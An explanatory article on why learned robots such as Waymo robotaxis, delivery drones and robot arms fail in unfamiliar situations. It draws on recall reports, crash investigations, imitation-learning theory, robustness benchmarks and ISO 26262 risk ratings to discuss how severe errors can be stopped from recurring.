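# Robot errors in unfamiliar situations and how to stop severe ones from recurring

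## Learned robots, unfamiliar situations and repeated failures

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a road in San Antonio, Texas, and slowed down but kept driving. The water swept the car into Salado Creek, and no one was injured (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*).

Waymo runs several thousand driverless taxis in American cities. These are learned robots, which get much of their behaviour from recorded examples and simulated practice, whereas a traditional factory robot repeats motions that an engineer specified in advance. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes how robots are gradually moving from assembly lines into homes, offices and shops. Nobody can list beforehand everything a robot will meet there, so some errors are almost certain. Makers and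 regulators have less influence over whether errors occur at all than over how much harm they do and whether they happen again.

### From sensor readings to movement

A learned robot runs the same loop many times a second. Sensors take readings, and perception software turns them into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead or a cup near the edge of a table. Prediction software estimates what the moving things will do next, a planner picks a course of action, and a controller converts the plan into commands for motors, brakes or joints. Each action changes the position from which the robot takes its next readings, so small errors can compound.

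According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) captures precise three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog or dust. Waymo's cars also carry detailed maps, which the software treats as one more input.

Engineers can keep the steps of the loop separate or merge them. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of each. The first is a modular delivery drone, with separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control. The second is a household robot arm that folds clothes and washes dishes, controlled end-to-end by a single neural network. This network is the arm's control policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings into actions.

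Training sets the network's many numerical parameters. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's output is close to what the person did. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises, often in simulation, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that earned a reward more likely.

After a collision involving a modular system, an engineer can check whether perception missed the pedestrian or the planner chose badly after perception had detected the pedestrian. At the flooded road, perception had registered the water and the fault was in a later stage. But people design the connections between modules, so the planner never receives information they did not think to pass on. Waymo also found its early collection of small specialised modules impossible to maintain at scale. An end-to-end network can use anything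 in the image, but engineers have a much harder time working out why it acted as it did.

Self-driving companies disagree about which to prefer. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end driving systems, while Waymo tried the same tools and concluded that a pure end-to-end system does not meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also reports that a model trained end to end now controls Waymo's commercial fleet, so the companies' approaches differ less than Waymo's conclusion suggests.

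Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose trajectories, and a separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Training adjusts the components together, but the system also produces an explicit list of objects and road features that the checking software can use. The information a system makes available for checking while it runs therefore probably matters more for safety than whether its components were trained together. A check still depends on the limits built into it, and this one did not stop the car in San Antonio from entering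 the water.

### What makes a situation unfamiliar

Training data is the set of examples from which a robot learns. Distribution shift occurs when the distribution of sensor readings x and correct answers y in those examples, P_train(x, y), differs from the distribution the robot meets in use, P_test(x, y). An unfamiliar situation is one that the training data represents poorly. Researchers call such situations "out-of-distribution", although Sinha and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

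In their household example, a robot learns to recognise cooking equipment partly from the background, because the pans in its training images sit in kitchens. When it works in a real home, it fails to identify a pan that somebody has left on the sofa. The general difference between the training images and real homes is distribution shift, and the pan on the sofa is one unfamiliar situation that results from it.

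A situation can be unfamiliar without any shift between training and use, because a finite set of training examples contains few cases of anything rare. In November 2026, a Waymo car came up behind police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) lists the episode among those that led California to ban the company's cars from the state's freeways. The situation was probably unfamiliar to the car, since drivers rarely encounter rolling roadblocks, but outsiders cannot check how many were in Waymo's training data.

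People set another kind of boundary, the operating domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a robot is approved to work. In driving, it is usually called the operational design domain. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle does all of the driving without human intervention, but only within restricted areas or conditions. A household robot's domain might be dry floors on a single storey, with no small children in the room.

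Training data doesn't have clear limits the way an operating domain does. Freeways were inside Waymo's operating domain when the car met the roadblock, so no rule kept it away from a situation its training had perhaps not prepared it for. A maker can close such a gap by gathering more training examples or by shrinking the domain. Waymo shrank the domain by withdrawing its cars from freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

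### Four sources of error

Unfamiliarity accounts for only some of what goes wrong, and the cause determines which correction has a chance of working.

Software that runs exactly as its makers intended can still fail in an unfamiliar situation. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Police often direct traffic, but an officer who disappears from view while doing so is presumably much rarer in training data.

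A software update can make a robot fail in a situation that the previous version handled correctly, which engineers call a regression. When American school buses stop with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, other drivers have to wait. In late 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had been stopping for school buses and then setting off too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo declared the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo's software already included features for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Combined with the new predictions, these features could cause a car waiting for a school bus to register itself as an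 obstruction and set off.

Hardware faults are an old problem in robotics, but in learned robots they can also make the robot's model inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone whose actuators, the parts that produce its motion, slowly degrade. Its learned model of how the drone responds to commands was accurate when the parts were fresh and becomes dangerously inaccurate as they wear, even though the model hasn't changed. Real accidents can also combine hardware problems with other causes. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) covers two Amazon delivery drones that fell out of the air four minutes apart. Faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing, and it cut power to the first drone's propellers at about 217 feet. According to the NTSB, a software update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse, and the new drone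 model lacked a backup sensor that its predecessor had carried.

The last source is human error, including errors by people the robot asks for help. Remote assistance is advice that a distant human gives to a robot operating by itself. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. The car arguably had a perception problem too, since it had to ask whether the school bus was signalling.

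The Austin incident had a different cause from the regression of the previous autumn, though the two would have looked identical to a parent at the bus stop. Waymo had finished repairing the regression two months before the incident, and no repair to the prediction software could have changed the agent's answer. Preventing that mistake calls for better training of the agents, a clearer prompt, or a second opinion before the car moves.

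### Recurrence in a machine, a fleet and an industry

A recurrence is a later failure of the same kind as a known one. Deciding whether two failures are alike enough to count is partly a matter of judgement. A parent would say that the school-bus failure had come back, while a software engineer might log the Austin incident as a new failure. Grouping failures by outcome catches more repeats, but engineers learn more about what to fix when they group them by cause.

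A failure can recur in the same machine, usually because of something particular to that machine or its surroundings. A household robot with a badly calibrated camera may drop cups every week while other robots of the same model work properly. Another robot with no hardware fault may repeatedly hit a glass table in its home because the training data included no tables of that kind.

A failure can recur in the same fleet, in a different machine with the same software. Public evidence is best for this kind of recurrence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Every driverless car in the fleet had the remedy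 software by 29 June. Even so, Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

A failure can also recur in another maker's product, because different companies' robots can encounter the same situations. Zoox, a robotaxi company, filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) for 105 vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Other companies' robotaxis could also drive into smoke, but the filing does not show that they have the same weakness. Showing that the same failure had recurred across makers would take comparable investigations of both products.

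When robots share software, their failures are best tracked across the whole fleet. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in each of Waymo's November 2026 recalls, would meet an odd situation about once a day even if each car met it only once in ten years. The shared software is liable to make the same mistake each time, whereas one human driver's bad habit does not appear overnight in thousands of others. Failures in a fleet can also cluster when several machines meet the same conditions together, as seven cars did in the Bay Area and two drones did in the rain.

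The connection that spreads an error can also deliver the correction. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on the day of the San Antonio flood, it placed new limits on where and when all 3,791 affected vehicles could drive. The school-bus update took longer, from 5 to 17 November 2025, because Waymo released it in stages. A staged release is slower, but if the update introduces a new error, fewer machines will be running it when somebody notices.

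Waymo's robotaxi recalls were a favourable case because the company owns every car it recalled and had no outside owners to notify or persuade. A company that sells robots to households, factories or hospitals may find that some are offline, running old software or modified by the buyer. Household robots may also repeat errors differently, since each one mostly operates in a single home, while a robotaxi drives around a whole city.

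### From an error to an approved correction

A known failure goes through several steps before the corrected robot returns to work: error, harm, detection, review, correction, test and approval. A weakness in any of these steps can let the failure recur.

An error does not always cause harm. Severity is how bad the harm is, not how often the error occurs. Waymo linked its school-bus regression to 12 citations and no collisions, but the same manoeuvre could kill a child crossing in front of the bus. A company that looks for errors only after harm occurs will learn about the worst ones too late to prevent that harm.

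The robot's own software may detect that the robot cannot continue safely and trigger a fallback, such as stopping, retreating or asking a person. Otherwise the maker has to find the error afterwards. Waymo uses a model called the "Critic" to examine driving records and flag poor behaviour for engineers. Waymo's field monitoring detected an event on 22 September 2025 that the company later identified as the first known case of the school-bus regression.

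During review, engineers look for the cause of the failure. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. The correction may then change the software, hardware, staff instructions or operating domain. Testing has to show that the new version handles the failed case and has not broken something else.

Approval is a decision that the corrected robot may work. The maker decides first, and other bodies may also have a say. Some makers and regulators rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, together with a remedy, which for software may be an update or a restriction on use.

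A formal recall can come weeks after the repair. NHTSA opened an evaluation of the school-bus incidents on 17 October 2025, and a Waymo committee decided on 30 October to release a corrective update. Every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report with NHTSA on 10 December. In November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

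## Why learned robots fail in situations unlike their training

A correction lasts only if it deals with the cause of the failure. In a learned robot, the cause may be a gap in the training data or a pattern the robot learned by accident, with no faulty line of code. Agia describes how open-ended variability, distribution shift and compounding errors together undermine robots in use. Much of the experimental evidence comes from robot arms, because researchers can repeat an arm's task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with a car in traffic.

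### Small errors that compound

In imitation learning, a robot is trained on situations that the demonstrator reached, but once it is working, its own actions determine which situations it meets. Suppose a person drives around a track a hundred times, always near the middle of the lane. The recordings contain almost no examples of a car with two wheels on the verge, so a control policy trained on them gets little training in steering back. A small steering error can then take the car towards the verge, where its next action is likely to be worse.

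*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a learned robot's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the control policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator met. The chance of at least one mistake during the task is then at most Tε. A mistake may put the robot somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it then incurs the full penalty of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The robot's expected total penalty therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most Tε × T = T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra penalty.

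With T = 200 steps and an average error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.2 and the worst cost is 200, so the robot may incur up to 40 units of extra cost. The extra cost reaches 40 only if the mistakes are concentrated at the start. If they are spread evenly over the task, the worst case is about 20, because later mistakes affect fewer steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 18 for these values. An engineer who tested the same predictor only on correct inputs would expect 0.2 mistakes.

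Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows in proportion to T, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Each of the T steps has probability ε of an error, and each error adds at most u, so the expected extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1, the example gives 0.2 units. But u can be much larger, since even an expert pilot may be unable to save a drone that has clipped a power line. When u is as large as T, the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

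The 40 and the 0.2 are also based on different error rates. A control policy that errs once in 1,000 steps in the demonstrator's situations may err far more often in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower this second rate. The robot runs its current control policy, an expert supplies the right action for every situation the robot reached, and engineers add those examples to the training set and retrain on the full set. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. Here ε is the error rate of the best control policy, chosen in hindsight, for the collected situations.

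"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. Collecting the training examples on a real road would mean letting an unfinished control policy get into dangerous situations, although DAgger lets the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds.

Both bounds count each action as right or wrong. That suits the buttons of a game controller, but a learned steering angle almost never equals the driver's angle exactly. Even an excellent imitator would be wrong at nearly every step, which puts ε close to 1 and makes the bounds useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures error as a distance instead. It studies systems so stable that the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast,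 so one would expect small errors to fade too.

They proved that this expectation can be badly wrong. In some stable systems, a control policy can have an error at least proportional to 1.05^H times its training error, where H is the number of steps. This holds for any policy that responds smoothly to the current situation alone and doesn't use cleverly chosen randomness. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000, so an error too small to notice in training can reach the ceiling.

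The proof uses two robots for which the demonstrations look identical. Each demonstrator's correction for drift would steady their own robot but destabilise the other. The recordings never show such drift, so the training algorithm has no evidence about how to respond to it, and any response it produces is wrong for at least one of the robots. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in operation rose. Random movements did better over time than any of the trained control policies, because the system's own stability damped them.

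This example was constructed as a worst case, and it doesn't show how many real robots behave this way. Several common techniques avoid the problem in the same example. They include action chunking, in which the control policy outputs a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out without revising them partway, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that action chunking helps if the machine is stable without correction. Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions also helps, because the recordings then include recoveries from small deviations.

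Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for some unstable systems, no method that trains only on recorded demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially. This could matter for machines such as a humanoid that falls over unless it keeps correcting its balance.

### Accidental cues

A robot can also fail at the first step because training fitted the control policy to the wrong thing. Imitation learning strengthens any pattern that predicts the demonstrator's action, whether or not the pattern is relevant to the task. If a tin of soup stands in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for that place" fits the data as well as "reach for the soup". Researchers call this shortcut learning. The household robot that recognised a pan only in kitchens was an example. An ordinary test will not reveal a shortcut if the test scenes contain the same coincidence.

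*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately broke the coincidences in tests of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. Developers usually compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, where the best models succeed more than 90% of the time. But LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' positions.

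In one task, a robot arm is told to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle normally stood. The arm made nearly the same movements as before even when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters. A model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

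Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *LIBERO-Plus*. On one group of tasks, the success rate of a model called OpenVLA-OFT hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always involved the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. This makes the model's high score on reworded instructions less impressive, since the wording had little influence on what the arm did. A household robot with this flaw could pass a test of reworded requests and still fetch the wrong item.

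### How far success falls when one thing changes

Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. They changed the objects' appearance or position, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Changing the objects' positions or the task lowered success rates the most, from above 90% to nearly zero. But π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks after the objects were moved, while the other two models failed every time.

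Fei and colleagues tested ten models against seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose of the arm | Reworded instruction | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
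| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or starting the arm from a different pose usually reduced success the most. Both change the geometric relationship between the image and the arm's movement, while a new tablecloth does not. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a lot. When the outside camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera, and a version without one succeeded in 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

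The two studies' results on moved objects seem to conflict, since π0 scored 70.4% on changed layouts in Fei and colleagues' tests and 0% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Fei and colleagues' layout category combines two changes. Adding extra objects to the scene barely affected π0, but moving the target object lowered its score sharply. The size of the move also matters, as π0 failed every time in Zhou and colleagues' tests once the object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units.

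Newer models do much better on the same test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% success on LIBERO for a model called ABot-M0, and 80.03% on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2% under the original conditions and 87.8% under the changed ones. Its success rate from new starting poses was 96.2%, compared with 6.6% for π0 the year before. Moved viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene were still difficult.

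ABot-M0 still failed about six times as often in the changed scenes as in the original ones, and ΔWAM nearly seven times as often. Some of the improvement may also not carry over to changes that LIBERO-Plus leaves out, because the benchmark has been public since October 2025 and developers can choose designs that do well on it.

All of these figures come from simulation, and *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that simulation often gives overly optimistic estimates. Tests on physical robots are smaller. *WLA³* (2026) covers six tasks on an AgiBot G1 robot, with object positions, lighting and backgrounds that were absent from training. The new model succeeded 81.9% of the time on average, compared with about 66% for π0.5, which was trained on the same demonstrations of the tasks. Robots that fail this often are still some way from being useful in a home.

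*Where Success Breaks* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm with a changed tablecloth and background, randomly placed objects, and light cut from 980 to 560 lux, all from one side. The arm still went through the phases of each task in the right order, and the main kind of failure was a near miss in the final phase. An arm can apparently bring a plug to the socket in an unfamiliar scene and still miss by a small margin.

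### Rare events

Researchers can easily test the effect of moving a camera because they know what to move. But many dangerous situations are missing from the training data because nobody thought to include them, or happen too rarely to supply many examples. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. They will have recorded an event that occurs once every 10 million miles about 20 times. Some of those recordings will be at night and others in the rain, so there may be only one example of a given combination of conditions. If an event occurs once every 100 million miles, Waymo should expect two examples and has about a 13% chance of having none.

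Rare events are common when taken together. If a thousand kinds of event each occur once every 10 million miles, one of them will occur every 10,000 miles on average. More driving gives the maker more examples of the kinds it has already recorded, but there will always be rarer kinds it has not.

Makers of robot arms have far less data. Huang and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of their ten tasks, which is a typical way to adapt a large pretrained model to a new workplace. A problem that occurs in one run out of a hundred has a 60% chance of appearing in none of those 50 demonstrations.

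Even when the data includes a rare event, a robot may learn little from it, because training algorithms usually minimise the average error, and 20 bad outcomes in 200 million miles hardly affect an average. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot trained on ten tasks. If engineers maximise its average performance, training may make it worse at sweeping the floor in order to make it better at loading the dishwasher. Its average performance in the laboratory would look good, but it would work badly for a customer who mostly wants the floor swept.

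Collecting the right data from a working fleet is also difficult. A delivery drone has little storage, so it has to discard most of what it records. Sinha and colleagues consider it insufficient to keep only the minutes before an incident. In a reliable robot, failures of the whole system are extremely rare even when individual components err often, and most of the useful examples would come from those smaller errors.

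### Confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs

People usually slow down when they come across something strange. Many learned models have no equivalent response, partly because of how they calculate their outputs. A network that sorts objects into categories computes a score for each category, then converts the scores into proportions with a function called softmax. Each category's proportion is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each category's score. The proportions always add up to 1, so the network must divide its whole output among the categories its designers provided.

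A network with the categories pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle might receive a camera image of a fallen tree. If some texture in the bark produces scores of 8, 3 and 2, softmax turns them into a 99% probability of a pedestrian. That probability shows only that "pedestrian" scored well above the other two categories, because softmax doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data.

Engineers can adjust a network so that its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. But they make this adjustment using a sample of data, and the match may not hold under distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues note that softmax outputs are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

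Many control policies for robot arms output only a movement, with no measure of confidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing, the arm reached for the empty spot as if the bottle were still there. Separate failure detectors can catch some of these cases, but whatever the robot does next, even standing still, must also be safe.

### Errors between modules

Whether a perception error matters depends on how the rest of the robot uses it. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird in the distance will probably be fine, but one that fails to detect a tree just ahead may crash. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge the whole system, since both misses lower the detector's accuracy score equally.

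Errors can also cluster in time, because the inputs during one trip resemble each other. Engineers train perception models on shuffled images from many trips and all kinds of weather, but a car driving on a foggy evening receives only foggy images. Suppose a detector misses an object in one camera frame out of ten. If the misses were independent, ten in a row would happen once in ten billion sequences, and the planner could safely wait for the next frame. But if the detector averages one in ten because it misses everything on foggy trips, which make up a tenth of the total, every foggy trip will have ten misses in a row.

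A change in one module can also expose another to situations unlike its training. Sinha and colleagues describe engineers training a model to predict how other aircraft react to a drone, using data collected while the drone flies slowly and cautiously. If the planner later flies aggressively, the other aircraft react differently, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate even though the prediction model hasn't changed. In Waymo's school-bus regression, a real case of trouble between modules, new predictions clashed with older features.

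The best-documented fatal case happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

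The software predicted her path differently under each label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect from her steady movement that she was crossing the road. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

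The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency response, to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

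Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. Before returning, it removed the one-second pause and arranged for the Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads. More training data would not have changed the pause or the discarding of positions, because both were design decisions, though more images of people pushing bicycles might have made the labels in Tempe more consistent.

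### Whether more varied training data narrows the gap

When the cause lies in the training data, the obvious remedy is more data. Sinha and colleagues report that the largest improvements in unfamiliar conditions usually come from training larger models on larger, more diverse datasets and adding altered copies of existing examples.

The comparison between π0 and π0.5 is probably the best evidence from robot arms that more diverse training data helps. Zhou and colleagues put both through the same tests. π0 failed completely once an object had moved by about 0.2 units, while π0.5, which had more diverse training data, could still sometimes find the object until it had moved by about 0.4 units. Beyond that, π0.5 failed every time too. It also had a larger architecture, which may explain some of the improvement.

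Fei and colleagues also conclude that diverse training makes models more robust, citing π0 and π0-fast, but their figures support this only weakly. OpenVLA-OFT did better than π0 under six of the seven kinds of change, all except noise in the camera images. Models can also become robust without a huge dataset. ΔWAM scored about two points above π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus without the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its competitors had.

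How well a robot handles new situations depends heavily on what varies in its training data. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a physical robot arm that was trained on images from several camera positions and tested from new ones. The arm succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task that required lining up its gripper precisely with a pair of headphones. With a method that trains the model to produce consistent actions across camera views, it succeeded in 14 of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at an easier task, moving a laptop lid. Training on several viewpoints was evidently not enough where depth was hard to judge.

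The theory of compounding errors supports collecting demonstrations that stray from the ideal path and return to it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the demonstrations spread out enough around that path, and the demonstrator reliably steers back towards it, then even with simple imitation the error grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially. Another fifty tidy demonstrations of the same movement would add little of this variety, yet many teams aim for tidy demonstrations. Huang and colleagues, for instance, took care to keep their demonstrators' movements consistent, which makes a small dataset easier to learn from but probably leaves out the untidy recoveries.

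A company with a fleet on the road can add the fleet's recordings to its training data, and retraining on corrections is a common fix. Sinha and colleagues warn that simply adding such recordings may leave robots still relying on accidental cues and prone to the rarest failures.

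## How the task determines the severity of an error

The simulated robot arm that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing closed its gripper on air and did no harm. If a kitchen robot made the same error with a pan that somebody had moved, it might tip boiling water over a child. More varied training data might make both errors rarer, but preventing the second matters far more.

### Risk as a product

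Engineers compare errors by their risk. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, quotes the definition in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Risk there is the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. For a robot it helps to split the probability in two:

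risk = P(error) × P(harm | error) × severity

P(harm | error) is the probability that an error, once made, hurts someone. Suppose a kitchen robot drops one mug in 100, one drop in 50 causes a small cut, and a small cut counts as 1 unit of severity. The risk per mug is 0.01 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0002 units. Suppose the same robot spills one pan of boiling oil in 10,000, and half of those spills cause a bad burn, which counts as 1,000 units. The risk per pan is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.05 units, which is 250 times the risk per mug, even though spills are 100 times rarer than drops.

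A better control policy mostly lowers the first factor. The other two depend largely on the task: who is nearby, how heavy and fast the robot is, and what it is holding.

The figure of 1,000 is a value judgement, and whatever the figure, enough small cuts will outweigh a death. One way to avoid this is to set a separate limit for each level of harm. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in AI-driven cars, gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class.

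### How ISO 26262 arrives at an integrity level

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 list the ways a system could malfunction and the driving situations where each malfunction could be dangerous, then give each combination three ratings. The classes below come from *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA that used the standard's first edition.

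| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
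| 4 | | High probability | |

Exposure is the chance of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Schildbach's shortcut for the lookup table is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any class number is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

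If a driverless shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian at 40 mph, the injuries could be fatal (S3), the shuttle is constantly among pedestrians (E4), and nobody on board can brake (C3). The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D. If the shuttle instead brakes too sharply at low speed and a seated passenger bruises a knee, exposure and controllability are the same, but the severity is S1. The sum is then 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, which is level B.

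The three ratings describe what would follow from a malfunction, not how likely the malfunction is. The resulting level determines how hard engineers must work to keep the malfunction rare. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives targets of 10 failures per billion hours at level D and 100 at levels B and C. If Waymo's 4,488 cars each ran for ten hours a day, they would accumulate about 16 million hours a year. Hardware that just met the level D target would then cause a dangerous failure somewhere in the fleet about once every six years, compared with more than once a year at the level B target.

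Learned control policies don't have a failure rate like hardware's, because software does not wear out or fail at random. Schildbach adds that even versions written by independent teams are likely to contain the same errors. ISO 26262 therefore relies on a careful development process for software. The standard also covers only departures from what the designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, applies when a network works as designed but misjudges an unfamiliar scene, and it uses ISO 26262's three ratings.

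The exposure rating suits unfamiliar situations poorly, since they are rare by definition. The ratings for a potentially fatal, uncontrollable hazard with very low exposure (S3, E1, C3) add up to 7, which gives it only level A. Brewer and colleagues stress that a low level doesn't make such a hazard any less severe. The exposure rating also describes how often one vehicle is in the situation, but a fleet of thousands may be in it every day. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 leaves the probability of harm implicit in these ratings. That worked for driver assistance, but a fleet operator probably needs the probability itself.

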